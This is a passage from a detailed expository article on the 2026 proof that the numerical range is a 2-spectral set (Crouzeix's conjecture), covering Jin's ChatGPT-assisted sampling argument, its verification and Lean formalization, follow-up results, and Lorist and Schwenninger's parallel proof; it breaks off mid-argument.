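Let Φ(f) be half of the integral of f against D, so that Φ(1) = I. The map Φ is positive: if a function has a non-negative real part on the curve, so does the matrix that Φ makes from it. (The real part of a matrix X is (X + X∗)/2, and it is non-negative when x∗(Re X)x ≥ 0 for every vector x.)

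Instead of applying Φ to f, Jin applies it to the functions (1 + wf)/(1 − wf), one for each complex number w with |w| < 1. The formula (1 + u)/(1 − u) sends every number u inside the unit disk to a number with positive real part, and wf always lies inside that disk. The matrices

H(w) = Φ((1 + wf)/(1 − wf))

therefore all have non-negative real part, and H(0) = Φ(1) = I.

Expanding the fraction shows what this achieves. Since (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) = 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + 2w³f³ + …, the matrix H(w) is

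I + 2wΦ(f) + 2w²Φ(f²) + 2w³Φ(f³) + …

The 2017 argument used the double-layer identity only for f, whereas H(w) combines the identities for every power of f under a single positivity condition. Lorist and Schwenninger, whose different proof in *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* (2026) followed Jin's by about a week, also credit the use of all the powers together for the improvement from 1 + √2 to 2.

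### The unwanted term becomes diagonal

Apply the double-layer identity to each power. If gₖ is the companion of fᵏ, then 2Φ(fᵏ) = Tᵏ + gₖ(B)∗. Putting this into the series for H(w) separates what one wants from what one does not:

H(w) = (I + wT + w²T² + …) + (w g₁(B)∗ + w² g₂(B)∗ + …) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + E(w).

The matrix E(w) collects all the companions. It is zero at w = 0 only because the companion of 1 is 1, which was the clue from the example. With the artificial companions, E(0) would be −I.

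The proof depends on the form of E(w) and requires no information about its size. Each gₖ(B) is a polynomial in B, so E(w) is a polynomial in B∗, which means it lies in the algebra generated by B∗. Its conjugate transpose E(w)∗ is therefore a polynomial in B, and so sends any eigenvector x of B to a multiple of x. Taking conjugate transposes again shows that x∗E(w) is a multiple of x∗.

So each eigenvector xᵢ of B comes with one unknown number ψᵢ(w), for which

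xᵢ∗E(w) = ψᵢ(w) xᵢ∗.

B has distinct eigenvalues, so it has n independent eigenvectors, which are also eigenvectors of T. In a basis of these eigenvectors, the unwanted term is therefore diagonal. This leaves n unknown numbers at each w instead of n², and they are all zero at w = 0.

The proof uses the eigenvectors of B rather than starting from T because f may take the same value at two different eigenvalues of B. T then has a repeated eigenvalue, and its eigenvectors no longer determine a basis. Jin thanks Elijah Winners in the preprint for suggesting this simplification.

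### The sampling step

The positivity of H(w) at every point w has a stronger consequence, which links the values of H at different points. Choose any points w₀, w₁, …, wₙ in the unit disk and any vectors x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Then

Σ xᵢ∗ [H(wᵢ) + H(wⱼ)∗] xⱼ / (1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j. The expression [H(w) + H(z)∗]/(1 − wz̄) is the Herglotz kernel. The inequality is true because one can write the whole sum as a limit of averages around the unit circle, and positivity makes every term in those averages non-negative.

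With a single point, the inequality adds nothing to the fact that H(w) has non-negative real part, but with two points it gives more. If the matrices are 1×1, H(w) can be written as (1 + u(w))/(1 − u(w)), and applying the inequality at 0 and w gives |u(w)| ≤ |w|, which is the Schwarz lemma, a basic theorem of complex analysis.

The kernel inequality holds for every choice of points and vectors, but nearly every choice gives an inequality containing the unknown numbers ψᵢ. The model's contribution was to find a choice in which these numbers cancel and what is left can be worked out.

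Any vector x splits into eigenvectors of B, so that x = x₁ + … + xₙ and Txᵢ = λᵢxᵢ. The eigenvalues λᵢ of T are values of f inside the curve, so none is larger than 1 in absolute value. For each i, the proof uses a sample at the point wᵢ = λ̄ᵢ/2 with the vector xᵢ. It adds one more sample at the origin, with a vector v to be chosen later.

Now collect everything in the sum that contains an unknown. Because xᵢ∗E(wᵢ) = ψᵢ(wᵢ)xᵢ∗, the unknown ψᵢ(wᵢ) always comes multiplied by

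xᵢ∗ [v + Σ xⱼ/(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4)],

with j running from 1 to n. (The other half of the unknown terms are the complex conjugates of these.) The 4 comes from multiplying two halves. Expand each fraction as a geometric series, 1 + λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4 + (λ̄ᵢλⱼ)²/16 + …. Multiplying xⱼ by a power of λⱼ is the same as applying that power of T, and multiplying xᵢ∗ by a power of λ̄ᵢ is the same as applying that power of T∗ from the right. The bracket therefore turns into something much tidier:

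xᵢ∗ (v + Px), where P = I + T∗T/4 + T∗²T²/16 + T∗³T³/64 + …

The matrix P is the same for every i. Choose v = −Px, and all n unknowns disappear at once, however large they are.

Giving the point wᵢ the eigenvector xᵢ, rather than a general vector, means that only one unknown number appears there. A sample at the origin adds no unknown of its own, because E(0) = 0, but its cross terms with the other samples contain every ψᵢ(wᵢ), so v can be chosen to cancel them. The same cancellation is possible with other points in the disk, but at most of them the remaining terms would be of no obvious use. At the conjugate eigenvalues, those terms are sums of powers of T.

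The proof no longer needs the bound |g| ≤ 1, on which the 2017 proof depended. Crouzeix and Palencia had to bound the companion because it remained in their final estimate. Here it drops out, and the algebra of eigenvectors replaces the size estimate.

### Two sums and one eigenvector

What remains after the cancellation involves P and a second sum with heavier weights,

Q = I + T∗T/2 + T∗²T²/4 + T∗³T³/8 + …

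The samples at the points λ̄ᵢ/2, paired with each other, contribute terms of the form

2xᵢ∗xⱼ / [(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/2)(1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ/4)].

The first factor in the denominator comes from (I − wT)⁻¹ and the second from the kernel. Splitting into partial fractions, with t for λ̄ᵢλⱼ,

1/[(1 − t/2)(1 − t/4)] = 2/(1 − t/2) − 1/(1 − t/4),

so these terms add up to x∗(4Q − 2P)x. The cross terms with the origin give −x∗(QP + PQ + 2P)x, and the origin paired with itself gives 2x∗P²x. Write Y for the difference Q − P. Most of this then cancels, and the kernel inequality becomes

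x∗(4Y − YP − PY)x ≥ 0.

It is true for every x, but one x is enough. Let x be a unit eigenvector of P, with Px = αx, and let y be the number x∗Yx. The inequality now reads 4y − 2αy ≥ 0, or

(2 − α) y ≥ 0.

Comparing the series for Y and P − I term by term shows that α cannot exceed 2. The coefficient of T∗ᵏTᵏ is 2⁻ᵏ − 4⁻ᵏ in Y and 4⁻ᵏ in P − I. Both are 1/4 for k = 1. For k = 2 they are 3/16 and 1/16, and their ratio keeps growing with k, so the coefficient in Y is never the smaller one. Since each T∗ᵏTᵏ is non-negative, y ≥ α − 1. If α were greater than 2, y would be greater than 1 and (2 − α)y would be negative, a contradiction.

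This applies to every eigenvalue of P. P is Hermitian, so x∗Px ≤ 2 for every unit vector x. P also contains the terms I and T∗T/4, and none of its other terms is negative, which gives

1 + ‖Tx‖²/4 ≤ x∗Px ≤ 2.

Hence ‖Tx‖² ≤ 4, so T never stretches a unit vector beyond length 2. Since T = f(B), this is the inequality for B.

### Why half the eigenvalue

The factor 1/2 in the sample points can look like a lucky guess, but there is a simple way to see where it comes from. Sample at τλ̄ᵢ, with τ any number between 0 and 1, and repeat the steps. The weights 4⁻ᵏ and 2⁻ᵏ become τ²ᵏ and τᵏ, the same cancellation works, and the eigenvalues of P come out as at most 1/(1 − τ). The last step then gives

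‖T‖² ≤ 1/(τ(1 − τ)).

The right side is smallest at τ = 1/2, where it equals 4. With τ = 1/3 the bound on ‖T‖ would be about 2.12, and any τ between about 0.22 and 0.78 would give a bound below 1 + √2.

The method does not depend on one exact scale. Someone who sampled at the conjugate eigenvalues and the origin but chose a poor scale would still have broken the 2017 record, and could then have found the best scale with a little calculus. The hard part was thinking to sample there and to use the origin to cancel the rest.

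### From B back to every matrix

The argument so far requires distinct eigenvalues and a smooth curve that encloses the numerical range without touching it. A general matrix A may have repeated eigenvalues, and its numerical range W(A) may have corners. Jin removes both restrictions by taking limits.

Replacing W(A) with the set of all points within ε of it removes the corners. If W(A) is a triangle, as it can be for a normal 3×3 matrix, the result is a slightly larger triangle with rounded corners. The enlarged region is still convex, and *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* proves that its boundary is always smooth enough for the integrals.

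For the eigenvalues, keep ε fixed and choose matrices B₁, B₂, … that have distinct eigenvalues and approach A. For a unit vector x, the points x∗Bx and x∗Ax differ by at most ‖B − A‖, so once Bₖ is close enough to A, its numerical range lies inside the enlarged region. The argument above then applies to f divided by its largest size on that region, and gives

‖f(Bₖ)‖ ≤ 2 × the largest |f| on the enlarged region.

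As Bₖ approaches A, f(Bₖ) approaches f(A), so the same bound holds for f(A). As ε then shrinks to zero, the largest |f| on the enlarged region tends to the largest |f| on W(A), which gives Crouzeix's inequality.

This last stage is routine, but it would fail if the constant depended on the eigenvectors. When A has too few eigenvectors, some of the eigenvectors of Bₖ become nearly parallel as Bₖ approaches A. Splitting a vector x into eigenvectors can then produce very large pieces that almost cancel, and an estimate involving their lengths would grow without bound. The bound ‖T‖ ≤ 2 does not depend on the eigenvectors, so it still holds in the limit.

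The result also extends to operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. If p has degree d, then p(A)x depends only on the vectors x, Ax, …, Aᵈx. These span a space of at most d + 1 dimensions, where the matrix theorem applies. Crouzeix had already used this reduction.

### A worked example

The matrix T with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6) has eigenvalues 0.6 and −0.6. The numerical range of a 2×2 matrix is an ellipse with the eigenvalues as its foci, and here the half-axes are 1 and 0.8. The largest |z| on the ellipse is 1, at the ends of its long axis. If f(z) = z, then B and T are the same. The norm of T is 1.8, so the conjecture's inequality becomes 1.8 ≤ 2.

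This is a boundary case because the ellipse touches the unit circle at 1 and −1. To apply the argument with the circle as the curve, one would first replace T with rT, where r is slightly less than 1, and then let r tend to 1. The calculations are the same with or without this step.

The companion depends on the curve. On the unit circle, the companion of f(z) = z is zero, so nothing needs to be cancelled. On the boundary of the ellipse, the companion is z/9, so the double-layer weight controls T + T∗/9 rather than T itself. The sampling step works for both curves with the same vectors.

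The sample points are 0.3, −0.3 and 0. For x, take the vector (1, 3). T sends it to (5.4, −1.8), which is 1.8 times as long, so this is the direction in which T stretches most. Splitting it into eigenvectors gives

(1, 3) = (5, 0) + (−4, 3),

where (5, 0) belongs to the eigenvalue 0.6 and (−4, 3) to −0.6.

The sums P and Q are easy to compute here, because T² is just 0.36 times the identity. Every even power of T is a multiple of I and every odd power a multiple of T, so the series collapse to

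P = (I + T∗T/4)/0.9919 and Q = (I + T∗T/2)/0.9676.

The vector (1, 3) is an eigenvector of T∗T with eigenvalue 1.8² = 3.24, so it is also an eigenvector of P. Its eigenvalue under P is α = 1.81/0.9919, about 1.825, the larger of P's two eigenvalues. The sample at the origin therefore uses the vector −1.825 × (1, 3).

One can check the cancellation by hand at 0.3. The eigenvector there is (5, 0), so only first coordinates matter. The sample at 0.3 contributes 5/(1 − 0.09), or 5.495. The sample at −0.3 contributes −4/(1 + 0.09), or −3.670, and the origin contributes −1.825. These add up to zero, so the unknown at 0.3 has no effect. The unknown at −0.3 cancels in the same way.

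On the same vector, scaled to length 1, Q gives about 2.708, so y is about 0.883. This is slightly more than α − 1 = 0.825, as it should be. The product (2 − α)y is about 0.155, which is positive. The last step of the proof uses only α ≤ 2. Using the actual value of α there gives ‖T‖ ≤ 2√(α − 1), or about 1.816, which is slightly above the true norm of 1.8.

The bound becomes tight as 0.6 is replaced by smaller and smaller values ε, with the corner entry adjusted to keep the ellipse's half-axis at 1. The matrix then has rows (ε, 2√(1 − ε²)) and (0, −ε), and its norm is 1 + √(1 − ε²). The largest eigenvalue of P is (1 + ‖T‖²/4)/(1 − ε⁴/16). Jin uses this family of matrices in the preprint to show that 2 is also the best constant in a related abstract problem.

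| ε | Half-axes of W(T) | Norm of T | Largest eigenvalue of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 and 0.8 | 1.800 | 1.825 |
| 0.3 | 1 and 0.954 | 1.954 | 1.955 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 0.995 | 1.995 | 1.995 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

As ε shrinks, the norm and the eigenvalue both rise to 2, so the proof's two bounds, α ≤ 2 and ‖T‖ ≤ 2, are both tight in the limit. At ε = 0 the matrix is 2J, where J is the matrix that shows 2 is the best constant. This matrix has too few eigenvectors for the sampling argument to apply directly. The matrices with small positive ε are the kind of approximations that the limit uses.

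### Old tools and a new choice

Most of the ingredients were already known. The positive weight and the identity that links it to f(A) and the companion were standard by 2017. The formula (1 + u)/(1 − u) and the Herglotz kernel are textbook material, and Jin includes a short proof of the kernel inequality mainly to fix the notation. The new part was how these were combined, by keeping the companion in the algebra of B∗ as an exact term instead of estimating its size, and then choosing samples that remove it.

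In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin credits ChatGPT with the idea of sampling the kernel at the scaled conjugate eigenvalues, with scale 1/2 for this problem, and of adding the sample at the origin that cancels the correction. Weisstein calls this contribution the key argument. That is fair, because without it there is only a positive family H(w) with n unknown functions and no better bound on T than before.

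According to the commentary from Washington University in St. Louis, Townsend and Greenbaum wrote that careful sampling had reduced the problem to a surprisingly simple positivity condition, 4Y − YP − PY ≥ 0. The conjecture is about all functions f on all numerical ranges W(A), but neither f nor W(A) appears in the condition, which contains only T and its powers. A student who knows what an eigenvector is can derive ‖T‖ ≤ 2 from it in a few lines.

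Specialists had reason to expect a harder proof. Much of the earlier work concerned the functions that make ‖f(A)‖ as large as possible, which are built from special products and conformal maps (maps that preserve angles) and which nobody can write down explicitly for a general matrix. That work had also produced a simple positivity condition. For such a worst function f and the unit vector x that f(A) stretches most, the conjecture would follow if the real part of x∗f(A)g(A)x were never negative. Lorist and Schwenninger recount that this condition holds for 2×2 matrices when the region is W(A) itself, but fails for some 3×3 matrices. The condition from the sampling step holds for matrices of every size and can be used without finding the worst function.

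## How the proof was revised, checked and used

No published account describes Jin showing the manuscript to a specialist before he posted it on 27 July 2026. Alex Townsend came across it three days later and seems to have begun corresponding with Jin only after that. Townsend and Anne Greenbaum then made the emails public through their SIAM News article, as 凤凰网 reported.

### Checking by hand

Townsend first wondered why, if the proof was right, nobody had found it in all those years. He told China Newsweek, in its article on 网易, that the first version covered the sampling step only briefly. He rederived the step with pen and paper and ran numerical tests. After several hours he was satisfied that it worked, and found it slightly magical.

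The proof is well suited to numerical tests because it implies more than the conjecture. It shows that the matrix P, the weighted sum of powers of T and T∗ from the last stage of the argument, never has an eigenvalue above 2. Anyone can test this by picking a matrix and a polynomial, scaling the polynomial so that its largest absolute value on the numerical range is 1, and computing P. A single eigenvalue of 2.1 would have exposed a mistake in the proof, even if the conjecture was true. A few thousand random trials without a failure make a mistake in the central step much less likely, though they don't prove that the step is correct.

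When Townsend was about 90 per cent sure, he asked Greenbaum and several other colleagues to check the proof separately. They checked it in different ways and all accepted it. Crouzeix also worked through the argument from the beginning, and Yicai Global describes his check as thorough. On 20 August he wrote to China Newsweek that he was very satisfied and that his conjecture had become a theorem.

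### The four versions

Jin replaced the first version three times in eleven days. The fourth went up on 7 August, and most later papers cite that one.

Jin credited ChatGPT with the sampling step from the first version on. The fourth version of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* includes a simplification that Elijah Winners suggested, taking the eigenvectors from B instead of from T = f(B). To see why this helps, suppose B is a 2×2 matrix with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, and f(z) = z². Since f maps both eigenvalues to 1/4, f(B) is a quarter of the identity matrix, and every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of it. It is then impossible to tell from f(B) alone which basis makes the unwanted term diagonal. Taking the basis from B avoids this problem without a workaround such as changing f slightly.

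Jin also widened the paper's scope. About half of the fourth version concerns regions and problems other than the original conjecture, and at least one of these results, on q-numerical ranges, was added later. These results depend on a more general form of the proof. For a convex curve, the positive weight adds up to 2I and the bound on the norm is 2. Jin shows more generally that if a positive weight adds up to mI, with m at least 2, and the unwanted term has the same algebraic form as before, then the bound is m. The sample points are then 1/m times the conjugate eigenvalues, rather than 1/2 times them.

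The first application is to an annulus, the ring between two circles. If a matrix A and its inverse both have norm at most R, where R > 1, then the eigenvalues of A lie in the ring between the circles of radius 1/R and R. The ring isn't convex, and the usual weight can fail to be positive along the inner circle. Jin adds (R/2π)I to the weight there, which is enough because of the bound on ‖A⁻¹‖. Along the outer circle, the bound on ‖A‖ lets Jin subtract I/(2πR) and keep the weight positive. The inner circle has length 2π/R and the outer one 2πR, so each change totals I and the two cancel. The total weight stays at 2I, and the constant for the ring is 2.

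No constant smaller than 2 works. For R = 2, let W be the matrix with rows (0, 1/2) and (2, 0), which is its own inverse and has norm 2. The function g(z) = (z + 1/z)/2 is at most 1.25 in size on the ring, but g(W) = W, so the ratio of the norm of g(W) to the maximum size of g on the ring is 2/1.25 = 1.6. Larger matrices of the same kind, of sizes 4 and 6, give ratios of at least 1.88 and 1.97, and the ratios approach 2 as the size grows.

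### The Lean version

In his commentary for Washington University in St. Louis, Wick says the Lean version of the proof helps make Jin's repository unusually transparent. He does not say which statement the code proves, or whether Jin or a model wrote it.

A small core program in Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. This check is most useful where human readers tend to skim, which in Jin's proof includes the convergence of the infinite sums, the smoothness of the enlarged region's boundary, and the limits that lead from B back to A.

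An axiom audit checks what a proof assumes. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. An author can postpone part of a proof by writing "sorry" in its place. Lean will continue with a warning, and the gap will appear in the list as an extra axiom. The list would also show any difficult ingredient that an author had assumed as a new axiom, such as the positivity of the Herglotz kernel.

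Reservoir's *Sendov's conjecture in Lean*, the directory page for a formal proof of another conjecture about polynomials, describes a careful audit of this kind. A script prints the axioms behind the main results and checks that the proofs avoid certain shortcuts, such as relying on compiled code instead of a kernel-checked proof.

None of this shows that the formal theorem matches the conjecture. If somebody defined the numerical range using vectors of length at most 1 instead of exactly 1, Lean would accept the definition and most readers would miss the slip. But for the identity matrix, the numerical range would grow from the single point 1 to the segment from 0 to 1. With p(z) = z − 1, the correct inequality bounds the norm of p(I) by 0, while the faulty one bounds it only by 2. A formal statement could also cover only matrices with distinct eigenvalues, or use a different matrix norm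 from the one in the conjecture. The kernel cannot detect such errors, so a person has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

More is known about a second set of Lean proofs. *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* (Luo, 2026) gives two further arguments for the constant 2, each with its own Lean check of the statements for polynomials and for rational functions. Luo, who works at ByteDance, also used GPT-5.6 Sol. Specialists have not settled how new these arguments are. O'Loughlin told China Newsweek that Luo had essentially reworked Jin's proof and added little, but *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* (Badea, O'Loughlin and Virtanen, 2026) lists Luo's work as one of three independent proofs. This question does not affect whether the theorem is true, because a formal proof of the right statement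 is enough to establish it.

### Papers that use the result

Specialists began to use the constant 2 almost at once. Most of them took the theorem from Jin and found their methods elsewhere.

*Sharp Spectral Constants for Scaled q-Numerical Ranges* (Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin, 2026) uses the proof most directly. The q-numerical range of A consists of the numbers y∗Ax, where x and y are unit vectors with y∗x = q. Dividing these numbers by q gives a region that equals W(A) when q = 1 and grows as q shrinks towards 0. A larger region should need a smaller constant, which O'Loughlin and Rani had conjectured to be the larger of 1 and 2q/(1 + √(1 − q²)).

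The proof starts with another description of the region. Let γ = (1 + √(1 − q²))/q. The region is the union of the numerical ranges of all matrices S⁻¹AS with ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ ≤ γ. These matrices represent A after a change of coordinates that doesn't distort lengths too much.

Now let f be the function, at most 1 in size on the region, that maximizes ‖f(A)‖. If this norm is above 1, the vector that f(A) stretches most is perpendicular to its image. A change of coordinates can therefore lengthen the image relative to the vector and multiply the norm by any factor up to γ. For factors below γ, the numerical range of the new matrix stays inside the region, so Crouzeix's inequality limits the new norm to 2. The original norm is therefore at most 2/γ. For q = 0.8, γ is 2, so the constant is 1.

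The argument uses Jin's theorem only for the constant 2. With the 2017 bound of 2.414, it would have given 2.414/γ. Aouichaoui and O'Loughlin note that Jin added a proof of the same inequality to the preprint while they were finishing their paper. Their method has the advantage of also working for other regions.

Badea and his co-authors proved the Clouâtre–Ostermann–Ransford conjecture, which keeps the algebra of Crouzeix's problem but not the geometry. It replaces the matrix A with a rule θ that turns functions into matrices and respects sums and products. A second rule α assigns each function f a companion function α(f). Suppose α sends the constant function 1 to itself and, whenever |f| ≤ 1, the average of θ(f) and the conjugate transpose of θ(α(f)) has norm at most 1. The conjecture is that ‖θ(f)‖ is then at most 2 for every such f. The problem arose from a question Ransford and Schwenninger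 asked in 2017, whether requiring α(1) = 1 would be enough to reach the constant 2.

Jin had proved the case in which all the matrices θ(f) share a basis of eigenvectors. In Crouzeix's problem, a limiting argument extends the result to the remaining matrices, because any A can be approximated by matrices that have a basis of eigenvectors. This is harder in the abstract problem, where a small change to the matrices might violate the assumption about the average. Badea and colleagues credit Jin with the shared-basis case and then prove the whole conjecture, even for operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. They start from the same functions (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) as Jin, but replace the sampling step with a lemma of Lorist and Schwenninger that doesn't require eigenvectors.

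Crouzeix and Greenbaum's *Update to: Spectral sets: numerical range and beyond*, dated 24 September 2026, revises their 2019 paper on regions with holes and cutouts. Here too, they cite Jin only for the theorem and take their method from Lorist and Schwenninger. Their main improvements are below, where the numerical radius of a matrix is the largest |z| for z in its numerical range.

| Region and condition | Constant in 2019 | Constant in 2026 |
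|---|---|---|
| Annulus, with ‖A‖ and ‖A⁻¹‖ below R | 2.41 | 2 |
| Convex region around W(A) with a circular hole or cutout | 6.46 | at most 4 |
| Annulus, with the numerical radii of A and A⁻¹ below R | 6 to 6.16, depending on R | 4 |

The constant in the second row depends on how much of the circle lies inside the convex region. It is 4 if the circle is a complete hole in the region and 3 if half of the circle lies inside. Jin's fourth version, seven weeks earlier, already had the 2 in the first row and the 4 in the third.

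The cutouts matter for the linear solver GMRES, whose error bound uses polynomials with p(0) = 1. If W(A) contains 0, the largest |p| on W(A) is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Cutting a disk around 0 out of the region can help if the remaining region does not surround 0. If one of these polynomials stays below 0.01 in absolute value on the remaining region, the residual is now guaranteed to fall to 4 per cent of its starting size, compared with about 6.5 per cent under the older constant.

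Greenbaum used ChatGPT 5.6 Pro in many parts of this work, according to the paper's disclosure statement.

### The complete version

In 2007 Crouzeix posed a stronger form of the conjecture, called the complete version, in which the coefficients of the polynomial may themselves be matrices. Such a polynomial F is a table of ordinary polynomials fᵢⱼ, and F(A) is the large matrix made of the blocks fᵢⱼ(A). The claim is that ‖F(A)‖ is at most twice the largest ‖F(z)‖ on W(A), however large the table is.

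Applying the ordinary inequality to each entry does not prove this. Suppose F is a column of 100 polynomials whose squared absolute values add up to at most 1 on W(A). Each block of F(A) then has norm at most 2, but combining these 100 bounds gives only a bound of 20 for the whole column.

A theorem that Vern Paulsen published in 1984 shows that the complete version is equivalent to the existence of a change of coordinates S, with ‖S‖·‖S⁻¹‖ at most 2, after which the inequality holds with constant 1 for all these functions at once. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has the unit disk as its numerical range. Rescaling one coordinate by a factor of 2 turns it into the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which has norm 1, so von Neumann's theorem gives the constant 1 on the disk.

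Neither of the first two proofs covered the complete version. Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma requires certain matrices to commute, and they generally don't commute when the coefficients are matrices. Jin listed the problem as open in the fourth version. In an August interview with ter Denge, in *UT researcher cracks 20-year-old maths problem*, Schwenninger mentioned another variant of the conjecture that was still unsolved, almost certainly this one, and said "AI won't be able to do that one yet either."

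The first progress was for small matrices. Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen (2026), in *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford Conjecture*, proved the complete inequality for matrices up to size 3×3; Crouzeix, Badea and Delyon had already dealt with the 2×2 case. This paper makes the most use of Jin's argument. Jin samples the Herglotz kernel at points of the unit disk, which suits a single function f. Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen instead sample at points of a ball with one complex coordinate for each function, so they can treat a column f₁, …, f_q together. Their version of P contains all products of these functions, and its eigenvalues obey the same bound of 2. F(A) therefore has norm at most 2 for a column of any length, and also for a row. With one function, the argument gives Jin's theorem.

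The proof stops at dimension three because of the step from columns to full tables. Looi (2026) gives a compact version of this step in *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three*. Suppose F is a worst case and ‖F(A)‖ is above 2. Cut the long vector that F(A) stretches most, and its image, into pieces of the same length as the vectors on which A acts. Because F is a worst case, changing it slightly cannot raise the norm, which implies that every piece of the vector is perpendicular to every piece of the image. The two sets of pieces therefore span perpendicular subspaces. In three dimensions, one of these subspaces must be a line, so the problem reduces to a single column, where the bound of 2 already holds. In four dimensions, both subspaces can be planes, and the argument fails.

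Åhag and colleagues found a counterexample to the complete version of the Clouâtre–Ostermann–Ransford conjecture, in which the constant is at least 2.002. The matrices in their example do not all commute with one another, whereas ordinary functions of a single matrix A always do. A proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality therefore has to use something that the general abstract problem lacks.

Their paper also draws on later work by Jin, who had posted another preprint on the conjecture on 1 September. They cite Jin's theorem on when the ordinary inequality needs the full constant 2, which happens only if the numerical range is a disk. They combine it with their own results to describe exactly which matrices up to size 3×3 need the full constant in the complete inequality.

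On 1 September, Badea and colleagues still described the complete version as open. OpenAI then produced two preprints, *The complete Crouzeix theorem*, dated 23 September, and *A direct proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality*, dated 26 September. On 31 October, Looi cited both as proofs of the complete inequality in all dimensions. The inequality is a corollary in the first preprint and the opening theorem in the second. The first preprint's subtitle refers to an optimal similarity (the kind of coordinate change in Paulsen's theorem) and a common positive boundary representation.

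Looi lists OpenAI as the only author of both preprints and does not say how the company found the proofs. If a model found them, Schwenninger's forecast held for less than two months.

Looi, of the California Institute of Technology, had completed an earlier proof for matrices up to 3×3 in early August and sent it to several colleagues that month. By the time the short version was ready, OpenAI's preprints covered matrices of every size, so Looi presents the paper as a shorter route to a known case.

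## A second proof by two specialists using the same model

Two mathematicians in the Netherlands, Emiel Lorist of Delft University of Technology and Felix Schwenninger of the University of Twente, questioned GPT-5.6 Sol about the same conjecture on 25 and 26 July 2026, the weekend before Jin posted the proof. They used the model's Pro setting. They learned of Jin's preprint on 28 July and posted *A solution to Crouzeix's conjecture* on 4 August, eight days after Jin's first version.

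Lorist and Schwenninger's work is the closest thing to a comparison for Jin's session. They used the same model on the same problem, but they were experts and asked the model questions instead of leaving it to work alone.

Jin's preprint was not yet online when the two specialists finished their sessions, so the model could not have found the argument there, the way ChatGPT did when Townsend asked on 30 July. But they posted their paper more than a week after those sessions, and for most of that time they knew that somebody else had reported a proof, so from 28 July they had some reason to believe what Jin's prompt had told the model to assume.

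### Nine years of earlier work

Schwenninger described the background to ter Denge of U-Today, the University of Twente's news site. The work began about ten years ago at a conference in San José. Schwenninger, then a postdoc, was playing with formulas in a hotel room instead of preparing a presentation, and saw a much simpler way to reach Crouzeix and Palencia's bound of 2.414. This simpler route is almost certainly the short 2017 proof, which Ransford and Schwenninger say they found at a workshop of the American Institute of Mathematics, then based in San José.

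Testing and refining that idea took another nine years. Schwenninger gives much of the credit to others, including Crouzeix and Jens de Vries, a PhD candidate. Jin's proof also drew on some of this work. *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* cites 45 works, six of which Schwenninger wrote or co-wrote.

One of the six, a 2025 paper by Schwenninger and de Vries, is about ρ-contractions, which are operators whose powers all equal ρ times a corner of the powers of one larger, length-preserving operator. The new proof starts from the case ρ = 2, so Lorist and Schwenninger were already familiar with this tool before they asked the model.

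### The questions they asked

According to their disclosure statement, Lorist and Schwenninger asked the model to review the earlier proofs of the 1 + √2 bound and to look for an advantage in using the powers fⁿ. The model pointed to a quantity for which a single bound holds for every n. They extracted a general lemma from this and wrote the proof themselves.

A simpler problem shows why such a bound is useful. Suppose ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ 11 for every n. Then every eigenvalue λ of A has absolute value at most 1, because |λ|ⁿ cannot exceed 11 for any n. An eigenvalue of 1.1, for example, would break the bound at the 26th power. A crude bound on all the powers of A can therefore give a sharp bound on its eigenvalues.

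Crouzeix's problem offers the same opportunity. If |f| ≤ 1 on a region, then |fⁿ| ≤ 1 there too, so the 2017 theorem bounds ‖f(A)ⁿ‖ by 2.414 for every n. The difficulty is finding a quantity that would have to grow with n if ‖f(A)‖ exceeded 2.

Schwenninger told ter Denge that Lorist had shown him "some results from ChatGPT Pro" in July, and that these fitted their earlier insights very well. Asked whether ChatGPT had solved the problem, he said no: "AI complemented our work by pointing towards a path that fitted our initial guesses." That matches the disclosure statement, although they had lacked that path for nine years. Schwenninger acknowledges this, and describes the final piece of the puzzle as something they put in with ChatGPT's idea.

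### The perturbation lemma

Let f be a function with |f| ≤ 1 on and inside a smooth convex curve that has W(A) strictly inside it. Let T = f(A) and Eₙ = gₙ(A), where gₙ is the companion of fⁿ. As in Jin's proof, integrating fⁿ against the positive weight gives Tⁿ + Eₙ∗.

A classical theorem of Naimark turns the positive weight into a statement about a larger space. There is an operator N on that space with norm at most 1, and a map V that places the original vectors inside the space without changing their lengths, such that

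Tⁿ + Eₙ∗ = 2V∗NⁿV for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The same N works for every n. V preserves lengths because the companion of the constant function 1 is 1, which is the property Ransford and Schwenninger singled out in 2017.

If every Eₙ were zero, T would have a 2-dilation, and the case n = 1 would immediately give ‖T‖ ≤ 2. The lemma gives the same bound for nonzero Eₙ, provided that each Eₙ commutes with T (EₙT = TEₙ) and that their norms all stay below some fixed number. Both conditions hold here. Eₙ and T commute because both are functions of A. Since |gₙ| ≤ 1, the 2017 theorem bounds the norm of every Eₙ by 2.414, though Crouzeix's bound of 11.08 would also suffice.

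The proof follows a single vector. Let κ = ‖T‖, and suppose that κ is greater than 2. Let x be a unit vector that T stretches by the full factor κ, so that T∗Tx = κ²x. The proof tracks the numbers

mₙ = Re x∗EₙTⁿx.

They stay bounded as n grows because Eₙ and Tⁿ do. The older positivity condition, which some 3×3 matrices violate, required the first of them, m₁, never to be negative. The new argument allows m₁ to be negative, but not by too much.

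The bound from above uses only n = 1. Let u = VTx − κNVx, which measures how far N is from copying the action of T on x. Expanding ‖u‖² produces the product of VTx and NVx, and the identity for n = 1 turns twice the real part of that product into κ² + m₁. Since VTx has length κ and κNVx has length at most κ,

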